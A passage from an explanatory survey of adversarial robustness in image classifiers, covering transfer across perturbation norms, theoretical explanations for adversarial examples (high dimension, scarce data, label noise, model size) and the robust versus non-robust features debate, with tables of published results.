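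| l_∞, ResNet-18 network | 4.4% | 65.3% | 57.4% |
| l_2, ResNet-18 network | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% |
| l_1 | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% |
| l_0 | 0.3% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| l_1, l_2 and l_∞ together | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% |

Protection transfers between some norms. Networks trained against l_∞ attacks do well against l_2 attacks, and those trained in l_1 or l_2 keep a good part of their robustness in every column. Protection does not transfer from l_∞ to l_1, or from l_0 to any other norm. The network trained on all three norms is weaker in each column than the l_2-trained ResNet-18, but the two come from different research groups and differ in more than their training norm.

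The limits partly explain this pattern. An l_2 limit of 0.5 prevents any pixel value from changing by more than 0.5. An l_1 limit of 12 lets an attacker move twelve values across their whole range, which is an l_2 change of about 3.5, or seven times the l_2 limit. But l_1 attacks can also succeed without large isolated changes. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, kept the l_1 limit fixed and also capped the change to each value. In 18 tests on undefended models, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success under caps of 32/255 or less, because they could spread the same total change over more values. The cap's benefit varied more among adversarially trained models.

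Gains in l_∞ robustness have carried over unevenly to other norms. Among the l_∞-trained CIFAR-10 models that Scionis and colleagues tested, robust accuracy in l_∞ rose from 51.5% for one of the older models to 67.8% for one of the strongest recent ones. Between the same two models, it rose from 58.6% to 70.3% in l_2, but only from 4.7% to 10.4% in l_1. On ImageNet, two l_∞-trained models with nearly equal l_∞ accuracy, 45.3% and 46.1%, scored 8.1% and 36.1% in l_1. How far protection spreads must therefore depend on something besides the training norm, and it cannot be predicted from the l_∞ score alone.

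Protection also carries over imperfectly between perturbation sizes within a single norm, though the problem is milder. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained separate CIFAR-10 networks at several values of ε in l_∞. The network trained at 1/255 had 93.1% clean accuracy but only 20.5% robust accuracy at 8/255. Training at 8/255 instead raised that robust accuracy to 43.1% but lowered clean accuracy to 84.1%. Protection transfers fairly well to smaller perturbations. At 2/255, the network trained at 8/255 was only three and a half points behind one trained at 2/255.

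Hou and Liu's alternative is a single network that receives ε as an extra input. A small added module turns ε into a scale and an offset for each channel of the network's internal features, and training draws a different ε each time. On CIFAR-10, this network reached 93.9% on clean images and 45.2% at 8/255, with 4.6% more parameters. For these results, ε was set to 0 for the clean images and 8/255 for the attacked ones, but whoever runs the network will not usually know which images an attacker has altered. Hou and Liu report that the network also transfers well when the ε it is given differs from the actual attack level. Results were worse on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, where the larger of their two networks reached 21.8% at 8/255, compared with 39.6% for a network trained at that level.

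## From 2018: Do high dimension, scarce data or small models make the weakness unavoidable?

Training against one kind of change often fails to protect against others, so the weakness may have a more basic cause than the choice of norm. From 2018, theorists used proofs to trace it to factors that no training method controls: the number of pixels or training examples, the difficulty of the computation, or the size of the network. Each proof relies on assumptions about the data, and several of these assumptions don't hold for photographs.

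### Small errors on high-dimensional spheres

In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples arise because classifiers make a few errors and their inputs have many dimensions. In their artificial task, every input lies on one of two concentric spheres in n-dimensional space, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to identify which one. They proved that any model that misclassifies a small constant fraction of the points is vulnerable to perturbations whose size shrinks as 1/√n.

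On a high-dimensional sphere, nearly all of the surface lies close to any equator. Each coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere in n dimensions is roughly normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. Of all error regions with a given area, a round cap has the fewest points near it, which makes it the defender's best case. With n = 500, a cap covering 1% of the sphere begins about 2.33/√500 ≈ 0.10 from the equator. A typical point is therefore about 0.10 from an error, although two random points are usually 1.41 apart. If the error rate falls to one in a million, the distance rises only to 4.75/√500 ≈ 0.21.

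The theorem does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors, and this task has one. That classifier measures the distance from the centre, puts the boundary at 1.15, and withstands any l_2 perturbation smaller than 0.15. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) shows that an algorithm can also learn a robust classifier from data. Random points on the inner sphere are almost always about √2 apart, while those on the outer sphere are further apart. If the algorithm links every pair of points closer than a threshold slightly above √2, the inner points form one cluster and the outer points stay isolated. Standard networks are extremely hard to train robustly on the same task when the dimension is high, so the difficulty comes more from the networks than from the spheres. *From Approximation to Emergence* also concludes that the sphere bound alone probably does not explain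 practical adversarial examples.

Perfect accuracy on real inputs does not guarantee robustness either. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) blamed codimension, the number of dimensions of the input space minus the number in which the data vary. If the images of a class vary in only a few directions, all the other directions lead away from the data. The training images give little information about where the boundary should lie in those directions, so a network can misclassify inputs very close to real images.

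Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also used concentric spheres to explain why robustness in different norms can conflict. The boundary that stays as far as possible from both spheres in l_2 is 0.15 from each. By their formula, the best boundary for l_∞ in about 500 dimensions comes within 0.033 of the inner sphere in l_2. They therefore objected to describing Mądry's MNIST network as overfitted to l_∞.

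### Classes that fill the cube

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, proved a result that applies even to perfect classifiers. An image with n pixel values between 0 and 1 is a point in an n-dimensional cube of volume 1. Suppose a classifier assigns less than half of the cube to some class. If the images that really belong to that class occupy a volume of at least ½exp(−πε²), then at least one of them has an adversarial example within an l_2 distance of ε.

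1. The classifier gives some other label to more than half of the cube.
2. Expand that other region by ε in every direction. An isoperimetric inequality, which limits how slowly a region can grow, guarantees that it now covers all but at most ½exp(−πε²) of the cube.
3. Only images in the uncovered part are safe from perturbations of size ε.
4. A class that takes up more room than this cannot fit inside the safe part.

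A uniform shift of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 has an l_2 size of 1.74. For ε = 1.74, the threshold is ½exp(−π × 1.74²), or about 0.004% of the cube.

That threshold is hard to exceed because small reductions in the range of each pixel value multiply across 3,072 dimensions. If every pixel value in a class stayed within a range of length 0.99 instead of 1, the class could fill at most 0.99^3,072 of the cube, or about 4 parts in 100 trillion. Even a range of 0.997 would reduce the volume to roughly the threshold. A class of photographs should be far smaller still, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values.

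The theorem's strength also depends on the norm. For attacks limited to 8/255 in l_∞, it requires a class to fill 49.8% of the cube, so it gives almost no information about the usual CIFAR-10 test. Shafahi and colleagues show that some regions do expand that slowly in l_∞, so this weakness is not just a flaw in their proof.

They also proved a stronger theorem about typical images. With a correction by Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, it states that a random image from the class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within ε with probability at least

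1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

Here U is the class's highest density relative to an even spread over the cube. At ε = 1.74, almost every image in an evenly spread class (U = 1) is vulnerable, but once U exceeds about 146,000, the bound falls below zero and guarantees nothing. The class in the example above, with pixel ranges of 0.99, has a U of at least 26 trillion.

Shafahi and colleagues did not think dimension alone explained the weakness. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that this leaves the best achievable robustness unchanged once ε is scaled to match. Ordinary networks nevertheless became much easier to fool on the larger digits. Adversarially trained networks matched the theory, tolerating twice the l_2 change when image width doubled. CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable than networks trained on 56-by-56-pixel digits,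 which have almost the same number of dimensions. Shafahi and colleagues attributed the difference largely to the greater variety of images within each CIFAR-10 class.

### Natural classes and human vision

A theorem about every possible classifier also applies to people. People still recognise most photographs after small l_∞ changes, so either the theorem's assumptions fail for photographs or its guarantee is too weak to matter. This argument is limited because nobody can compute gradients through a person's visual system to search for the worst perturbation, and people do fail to recognise the original class in some CIFAR-10 images attacked at 8/255. But people are still far more robust than the networks, and that gap needs another explanation.

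In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023), Pal, Sulam and Vidal proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated, with nearly all of its probability in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. Concentration alone is not enough, because two concentrated classes may still lie next to each other. If the classes are also sufficiently separated, a robust classifier does exist.

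Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues checked the first condition on photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated pictures labelled by the program that made them. For each class, they found the smallest box that contains all its images and has sides aligned with the main directions in which the images vary. They wrote the box's volume as exp(−λn). On 32-by-32-pixel seed images, λ averaged 0.80, which gives a volume of about exp(−2,458), compared with the threshold of about exp(−10) given above for CIFAR-10, whose images are the same size. At 96 by 96 pixels, λ averaged 2.91, so the volume shrank faster than exponentially as n grew.

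The calculation needs more images than dimensions, so they had to create most of the images by flipping, rotating, cropping and filtering the originals. The volumes are therefore rough estimates, but the gap is so wide that the cube theorem almost certainly implies nothing about these classes. It is much harder to measure whether the classes are also far enough apart.

### Attacks get easier at higher resolution

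Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that higher resolution makes networks easier to fool, which might not be expected if the inevitability theorems don't apply to photographs. They reduced the same pictures to four sizes, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, and trained separate networks at each size. The 192 networks covered four architectures and four training regimes, including adversarial training. For each network, they measured the mean squared change per pixel value that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

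The table shows the most robust network at each size. The typical change is the square root of the mean squared change.

| Dataset | Typical change, 64 × 64 | Typical change, 400 × 400 | Fall in mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6/255 | 1.7/255 | 15 times |
| Food | 4.5/255 | 1.9/255 | 6 times |
| AI-generated pictures | 2.2/255 | 0.5/255 | over 20 times |

Undefended networks showed the same trend, so the adversarial training recipe cannot be the whole cause. In most cases, attacks that force a chosen wrong label also needed less change relative to ordinary attacks as size increased. For seeds, they required 3.8 times the mean squared change of an ordinary attack at the smallest size and 2.3 times at the largest. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the effect comes mainly from geometry, the data or the networks.

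Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, had already made a case for the networks. Consider a single neuron connected to d pixels. Developers usually start training with random weights of typical size 1/√d, because larger weights would make the signal grow from layer to layer and smaller ones would make it fade. In the worst case, an l_∞ attack then moves the output by about

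ε · d · (1/√d) = ε√d.

Goodfellow's linear argument had predicted that vulnerability grows in proportion to the input dimension d, not √d, because it assumed that the size of the weights stays fixed as d increases. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the √d rule holds at the start of training for a wide range of standard networks, almost regardless of architecture.

They then tested trained networks by enlarging CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side, copying neighbouring pixels, which added no information. Clean accuracy did not depend on image size, but the gradients grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability rose with them. PGD training weakened the dependence on size, and strong enough training removed it, at about the point where clean accuracy began to fall. The attacks changed each pixel by only 0.08% of its range, or 0.2/255, so they tested the linear approximation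 where it is most accurate.

The √d rule can also be checked against the 2026 experiments. Going from 64 to 400 pixels per side multiplies the number of dimensions by 39, so the mean squared change needed to fool an undefended network should fall by a factor of 39. For one architecture, ResNet-50, it fell by a factor of about 8 on pictures of food and about 130 on AI-generated pictures. Both fell, as the rule predicts, but the content of the images clearly matters as well.

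Lowering the resolution is not a good remedy, because it removes real detail that an adversarially trained network can use. On a 12-class set of ImageNet photographs, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues got a better balance of accuracy and robustness from PGD training at full size than from shrinking the images.

### Too few examples

A robust classifier may exist but be impossible to learn from the available data. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compares the number of examples needed for ordinary and robust accuracy in a simple model of the data. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and d input coordinates. Coordinate i equals yθᵢ plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, which grows as d^¼. The learner does not know the θᵢ, which have a typical size of 1.

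With d = 10,000, θᵢ = ±1 and σ = 6, the learner can build a linear classifier from a single training example by multiplying each input coordinate by the label and using the results as weights. Each weight is then off by about 6, six times the size of the θᵢ it estimates. On new data, these errors mostly cancel, and the classifier is right 99.7% of the time. An l_∞ attacker with ε = 0.25 shifts every coordinate against the sign of its weight, so the errors add up and accuracy drops to about 28%. If the learner averages ten examples, the weights become accurate enough that the same attack almost never succeeds.

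In general, one example is enough for ordinary learning in this model, while robust learning needs a number n that satisfies

c · ε²√d / log d ≤ n ≤ c′ · ε²√d,

where c and c′ are constants. The lower limit applies to every learning algorithm, and below it the expected robust accuracy is barely better than 50%. The attacker doesn't even have to adapt to each input, because one perturbation per class is enough.

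For some data, a suitable classifier can become robust without these extra examples. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose values are all +1 or −1, each agreeing with its class slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many examples to become robust. But a classifier that first rounds each value to the nearer of +1 and −1 can become robust from a single example for any ε below 1, since rounding undoes the attack. MNIST is close to this case, and adding a thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of training examples needed for robustness there, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

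CIFAR-10 networks show signs of too little training data. Schmidt and colleagues used PGD training to produce a network that correctly classified almost all of the attacked training images but fewer than half of the attacked test images. As they added training images from SVHN, a larger set of photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy.

The theorem assumes that the learner has no useful prior knowledge of θ. An algorithm that suits real images but would fail on most other values of θ could succeed with fewer examples. Human vision is therefore a weaker objection to this theorem than to the cube theorem. People may be robust because they have seen far more than 50,000 small images, or because evolution has supplied the prior knowledge.

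### Wrong labels

Mislabeled training data can also create adversarial examples directly. If a photograph of a cat is labeled "dog" and the network learns that label, every similar cat photograph has a misclassified image close by. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, proved that even a little label noise can make most inputs vulnerable. Suppose that small balls of radius ρ, each containing only one class, cover most of the data. With enough training examples, almost every ball contains at least one with a wrong label. Any classifier that fits all the training labels, whatever its architecture, then has an error within 2ρ of every point in such a ball.

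For 1,000 equally likely balls and 1% wrong labels, the theorem needs about 990,000 examples to guarantee the result with 95% probability. Whether the guarantee holds for a dataset of realistic size therefore depends on how many small balls it takes to cover the data, and that number is unknown for photographs.

Sanyal and colleagues tested the idea by giving random labels to a growing share of MNIST training images. Networks that fitted these labels became much easier to fool, while their error on clean images rose far more slowly. In a simplified version with two digits, most adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training images in the network's internal representation. Changing the supposed cause therefore changed robustness, as the second condition for a cause requires.

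Adversarial training partly prevents networks from fitting random labels. When 15% of MNIST training images had random labels, an ordinary network fitted all of them, while an adversarially trained one got 997 training images wrong, of which 994 had random labels. But about 8,100 of the 9,000 random labels should have been wrong, so the adversarially trained network must still have learned most of the wrong labels.

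Adversarial training also fails to learn some unusual but correctly labelled images, which look much like mislabelled ones during training. Sanyal and colleagues found pairs of images, one a rare training image and the other a very similar test image, that an ordinary network classified correctly but a robust network got wrong. This explains part of the loss in clean accuracy.

Sanyal and colleagues attribute the weakness both to wrong labels in standard datasets and to the features that networks learn, so they say that correcting the labels would not be enough. On CIFAR-100, whose hundred classes form larger groups, they trained one network on the hundred detailed labels and another on the groups alone. When both were scored only on the group, the network trained on detailed labels was harder to fool at every perturbation size tested. Both networks were trained on the same images, so the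 detailed labels must have led to more robust features.

### Robust classifiers that are hard to find

More data will not help if no practical algorithm can use it. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) constructs a classification task for which a robust classifier exists, but a broad family of learning methods cannot find it in practice. These methods, which include the gradient descent used to train networks, learn from estimates of statistical properties of the data, such as averages, rather than from individual examples. The number of estimates needed to learn the task robustly grows exponentially with the dimension.

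Later that year, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) strengthened both halves of the result. In its new task, a classifier exists that tolerates perturbations about as large as the inputs themselves. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, the task is hard for every efficient algorithm. A pseudo-random generator turns a short random string into a long one that no efficient procedure can tell from true randomness. This lets the task contain a pattern that no efficient algorithm can find.

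These results prove that a robust classifier can exist even when training cannot find it. The researchers built the tasks to be hard, so the results give little reason to think that classifying photographs is hard in the same way. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 also finds partly robust networks without an exponential amount of computation.

Computational hardness could also help the defender. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) presents a task and a classifier for which adversarial examples exist, but an attacker with limited computing power rarely finds them. This resembles gradient masking, but the protection rests on a stated hardness assumption rather than on the failure of the attacks tried so far.

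### Too few parameters

The number of parameters a network has may also limit how smooth it can be. A function's Lipschitz constant, written Lip(f), is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input. A network with a small Lipschitz constant cannot change its answer sharply after a small l_2 perturbation. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting noisy data smoothly takes far more parameters than just fitting it. For n training examples in d dimensions and a model with p parameters,

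Lip(f) ≳ τ · √(nd/p),

where the sign ≳ means "at least, apart from constants and logarithmic factors". The number τ measures how far the model's training error falls below the noise in the labels, the part that nobody could predict from the inputs.

The proof compares how unlikely it is for one smooth function to fit the noise with how many functions the model can represent.

1. To get below the noise level, the function's outputs on the training inputs have to follow the random noise in the labels.
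2. Fix one function with Lipschitz constant L before drawing the data. Bubeck and Sellke assume that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that the outputs of any such function cluster around their average, with a spread of about L/√d.
3. A function that is nearly constant can follow the noise only by luck. The probability is at most about exp(−ndτ²/L²), apart from constants.
4. Placing the p parameters on a fine grid gives a finite list of functions, with roughly exp(p) entries apart from logarithmic factors in the exponent, such that every function in the model is close to one on the list.
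5. For any of them to fit the noise, the length of the list has to make up for the small probability, so p must be at least about ndτ²/L². Solving for L gives the law.

Fitting n examples takes about n parameters, but keeping the Lipschitz constant near 1 as well takes about nd when τ is a fixed constant. The table applies these estimates to the usual datasets, again leaving out constants and logarithms.

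| Dataset | Examples, n | Dimensions, d | Parameters for a smooth fit, nd |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 784 | 47 million |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 3,072 | 154 million |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 pixels | 1.28 million | 150,528 | 193 billion |

For a CIFAR-10 network with 11 million parameters, the lower limit on the Lipschitz constant is √(154/11) ≈ 3.7 times the limit for a network that just meets the requirement. A huge network can still be rough, and the law doesn't provide a way to train a smooth one.

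The factor d depends on assuming isoperimetry. If photographs vary in far fewer than 3,072 directions, the count in the table is too high. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops the assumption and proves two limits for any data in a bounded region. One grows as √(n/p), which requires only about n parameters. The other grows as n^(1/d) and applies however large the model is, but for CIFAR-10 it is 50,000^(1/3,072), or about 1.004. It matters only when the number of examples is exponentially large in the dimension. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) recovers the original formula for some data with heavier tails than isoperimetry allows, given an extra condition on the model's capacity, but it does not show that the law covers photographs.

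A smooth fit to the training data also differs from robust accuracy on new data. Bubeck and Sellke called the connection between the two a "fantastic open problem", and More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, took it up. They considered a function with Lipschitz constant L, label noise with variance σ², and an attacker with an l_2 limit of ρ. If the training error is at most σ² − τ, the robust error on new data exceeds the robust error on the training data by at least

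σ² − (√(σ² − τ) + Lρ)².

With σ² = 0.25, a training error of 0.16 and Lρ = 0.05, the gap is at least 0.25 − 0.45² = 0.0475. More and colleagues used this inequality to derive lower bounds on L. Over all functions with a given Lipschitz constant, the bound grows as n^(1/d), the same rate Wu and colleagues found. Over only those functions with small robust error, the bound also depends on ρ.

The connection is still weak. The guaranteed gap is largest when ρ = 0, where it describes ordinary overfitting, so the inequality does not show that robust accuracy is harder to carry over to new data than ordinary accuracy. The analysis uses squared error, whereas classifiers usually train on cross-entropy. It also leaves out the number of parameters, so it does not connect the law's main claim, that larger models can fit data more smoothly, to accuracy under attack.

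## From 2019: Predictive patterns that people cannot see

A group at MIT that included Mądry argued that many adversarial examples arise because networks learn patterns that do predict the label. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any such pattern, and some highly predictive ones are so faint that a small perturbation can reverse them, so a network can become fragile by learning exactly what training rewards. Explanations based on high dimension, scarce data or small models instead treat adversarial examples as accidents of geometry or signs of incomplete learning.

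### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) made this argument precise in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, using a data model that Tramèr and Boneh later used to study conflicts between norms. In this model, one strong feature matches the label with probability p, and each of many weak features leans towards the label by a small amount η. The earlier example had p = 0.95, η = 0.03 and 10,000 weak features. The sum of those weak features has mean ±300 and standard deviation 100, and an l_∞ attack with ε = 0.06 reverses that mean without affecting the strong feature.

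A classifier can combine the two kinds of feature. Suppose it follows the strong feature unless the weak sum points the other way by more than a threshold T. If Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, then

clean accuracy = 0.95 · Φ(3 + T/100) + 0.05 · Φ(3 − T/100),

robust accuracy = 0.95 · Φ(−3 + T/100) + 0.05 · Φ(−3 − T/100).

| Threshold T | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (ε = 0.06) |
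|---|---|---|
| 0 (the weak features decide alone) | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| 49 | 99.95% | 0.6% |
| 200 | 99.2% | 15.1% |
| 300 | 97.5% | 47.5% |
| 400 | 95.8% | 79.9% |
| No limit (the strong feature decides alone) | 95.0% | 95.0% |

A threshold of 49 gives the most accurate classifier possible for these data, and it gets more than 99% of inputs wrong under attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that no other design escapes the trade-off:

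1. On clean data, the strong feature contradicts the label 5% of the time. The weak features then point to the right answer.
2. Under attack, the weak features point to the wrong answer, and the strong feature is right 95% of the time.
3. Both situations produce inputs whose strong feature points one way and whose weak features point the other. The inputs look the same, so the classifier has to treat them the same way.
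4. If it sides with the strong feature, it is wrong in the first situation and right in the second, which is 19 times as common.

Robust accuracy is therefore at most 19 times the clean error rate, or p/(1 − p) times in general. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, however much data it is trained on. If the weak features are slightly stronger (η of at least 0.04 in this example), standard training on unlimited data produces a linear classifier with over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training instead produces a classifier that uses only the strong feature.

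The trade-off depends on the strong feature being imperfect. If p were 1, a classifier could be both accurate and robust, and people's ability to recognise photographs suggests that real images might allow this. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, and that a network may rely on fragile features even when a perfect classifier exists. Their experiments fit the idea that the loss of accuracy does not come from too little data. Adversarial training improved clean accuracy with small training sets, especially on MNIST, but reduced it with the full training sets.

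### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, extended the argument to real images. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, they distinguish three properties:

- A feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is at least some positive number ρ, so that the feature correlates with the label.
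- It is robustly useful if the average of the lowest value of y · f(x + δ), over all allowed perturbations δ, is at least some positive number γ.
- It is useful but non-robust if it is useful on clean data and the attacker can make the second average negative.

In the example above, the strong feature has a usefulness of 0.90 on clean data and 0.84 under attack. The weak sum, once scaled, has a usefulness of 0.95 on clean data and −0.95 under attack. Ordinary training responds only to usefulness on clean data, so it favours the weak sum.

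The definition depends on the allowed perturbations. The strong feature is robust to this l_∞ attack but not to the l_1 attack with a budget of 2 that Tramèr and Boneh used to flip it. The definition is also loose enough that a robust, predictive feature mixed with a fragile, useless one can count as a useful non-robust feature, as Goh (2019) pointed out in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*. The case for non-robust features in photographs therefore depends more on experiments than on the definition.

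### Filtering the training images

If non-robust features make networks fragile, removing them from the training images should make an ordinary network more robust. Nobody can list these features, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to filter them out.

1. Train a network adversarially and take the outputs of its second-to-last layer as the features it uses.
2. For each training image, pick another training image at random as a starting point.
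3. Adjust the starting image's pixels by gradient descent until the network's features closely match those of the first image.
4. Give the result the first image's label.

Any pattern that the robust network ignores should stay as it was in the randomly chosen starting image, where it is unrelated to the new label. The researchers then trained an ordinary network on the filtered images, without any attacks, and tested it on the original CIFAR-10 test images. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter.

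| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust, l_2, ε = 0.25 | Robust, l_2, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, images filtered by a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images filtered by an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

This experiment directly tests the second condition for a cause, because only the training images change. It rules out any claim that ordinary training or a standard network architecture produces fragile networks regardless of the data. But training on the filtered images gives much less robustness than adversarial training does. The filter also comes from adversarial training, so the experiment does not show how to avoid it.

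### Learning from wrong labels

The second experiment tests whether non-robust features are enough to classify images. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image by at most 0.5 in l_2 so that an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen class, and then labeled it as that class. In one version they chose the class at random. In the other they used the class after the true one in the list, so every deer was labeled "dog" and every dog "frog". To a person, most labels in the first dataset and all labels in the second look wrong.

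They trained new networks on these images and tested them on unaltered images with correct labels.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet (nine groups of animals) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, next-class labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% accuracy. Only the perturbations systematically linked the random labels to the images, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also predict the labels of ordinary images. They can't merely exploit quirks of one network or one training set.

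The random-label version has a loophole because a perturbation can add a faint trace of a robust feature, such as a slightly bluer background for "ship". The visible features no longer predict the label, so a new network can learn from that trace. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a linear classifier using only provably robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images after training on the random-label version, but only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, after training on the next-class version.

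The next-class version closes the loophole because its visible features consistently point to the wrong answer. A network that relied on them would call an unaltered deer a dog. The network trained on this version labelled 43.7% of test images correctly and gave the next class for only 16.2%. When Ilyas and colleagues instead made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network, the network trained on the resulting images labelled only 5.8% of test images correctly and gave the next class for 65.5%. Such perturbations evidently contain far fewer of these predictive patterns.

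Predictive patterns also help explain why attacks transfer. Two networks trained separately on similar data are likely to learn the same patterns, so a perturbation that reverses them fools both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the next-class images. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

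*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that such patterns are common in medical images as well as in the photographs usually studied. A pattern that helps on average can still mislead a network on particular images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which robust networks do better than ordinary ones, and attributes the ordinary networks' errors to non-robust features.

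### Adversarial examples without predictive patterns

The title *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* suggests that all adversarial examples work this way. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that they do not. He searched for perturbations that fool one network f but leave ten others, trained on the same task, with the right answer. In symbols, the attack looks for an image x within ε of the original that minimises

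L(f, x, wrong label) + average over the ten networks of L(fᵢ, x, right label).

The second term discourages any change that the other networks would also respond to. Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment with these perturbations. The table gives his results for ε = 8/255 in l_∞.

| Perturbation | Fools the attacked network | Fools a newly trained network | Retrained network: correct class | Retrained network: next class |
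|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

His perturbations fool the original network almost every time, but they hardly transfer to other networks, and a new network trained on them learns nothing useful. Every image near enough to a decision boundary may have perturbations of both kinds, and the choice of attack determines which kind a researcher finds.

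Nakkiran also built a dataset with no naturally fragile pattern. Each image is all black or all white with a little noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale from −1 for black to +1 for white, a simple classifier withstands any l_∞ change up to 0.9. But when a network was trained until it fitted 99.9% of the 10,000 training labels, a change of 0.01 was enough to change its answer on almost every test image. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust. The fragility came from fitting the wrong labels, and Sanyal and colleagues later found the same mechanism on MNIST.

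Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied to the commenters in *Discussion and Author Responses* and accepted both results. They said they had never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs or that the dataset alone produces them. They claimed that networks would still be vulnerable if every bug were fixed, because useful non-robust features would remain. They also welcomed the finding that Nakkiran's perturbations do not transfer, since their theory links transfer to shared predictive patterns.

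In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues also cited the 43.7% and 16.2% results as evidence that networks prefer non-robust features to visible ones when the two conflict. This claim is less secure, because in Nakkiran's l_∞ test with ordinary PGD, 40.4% of answers followed the visible features and 23.7% followed the non-robust ones. Non-robust features were still useful in that test, but how strongly a network prefers them seems to depend on the norm and on the details of the attack and training. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) still distinguishes adversarial examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which do not.

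### Other ways of learning

A pattern might be useful only because of how classifiers learn. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues tested this with three methods that learn from images without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image. Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion training teaches it to remove noise.

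They trained each method on images filtered by a robust or an ordinary network, then trained a simple linear classifier on the resulting features. They divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy obtained with original images and took the lowest ratio among the three methods and ordinary supervised learning. On CIFAR-10, this lowest ratio was 0.791 for the robust features and 0.307 for the non-robust ones. Attacks transferred well between supervised networks with different architectures, but poorly between networks with the same architecture trained with different methods.

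Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of learning. This narrows the theory without refuting its main claim. Training a model to fill in missing patches does little to make it learn a pattern too faint to affect the picture, even if the pattern predicts the label well. Most image classifiers learn from labels, and the patterns are useful to them. But the result weakens the idea that these patterns are as much a part of the objects as ears or tails, and it suggests that a different training method might not pick them up.

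Their other finding is more relevant to whether filtering removes a cause. Ordinary networks trained on images filtered by an l_2-robust network kept 18.9% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 0.5 in l_2, close to the earlier 21.9%. In l_∞ at 4/255, however, accuracy in one case was only 12.4%, and when they compared all four kinds of learning on another filtered dataset, the lowest figure was 0.23%. Some protection therefore remains under a stronger attack, but it is small and does not carry over reliably to other settings.

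People can detect the patterns to some extent. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical analysis, describes experiments in which people guessed which label a computer would give to an adversarial image. They did well above chance on most of the images.

### Feature purification

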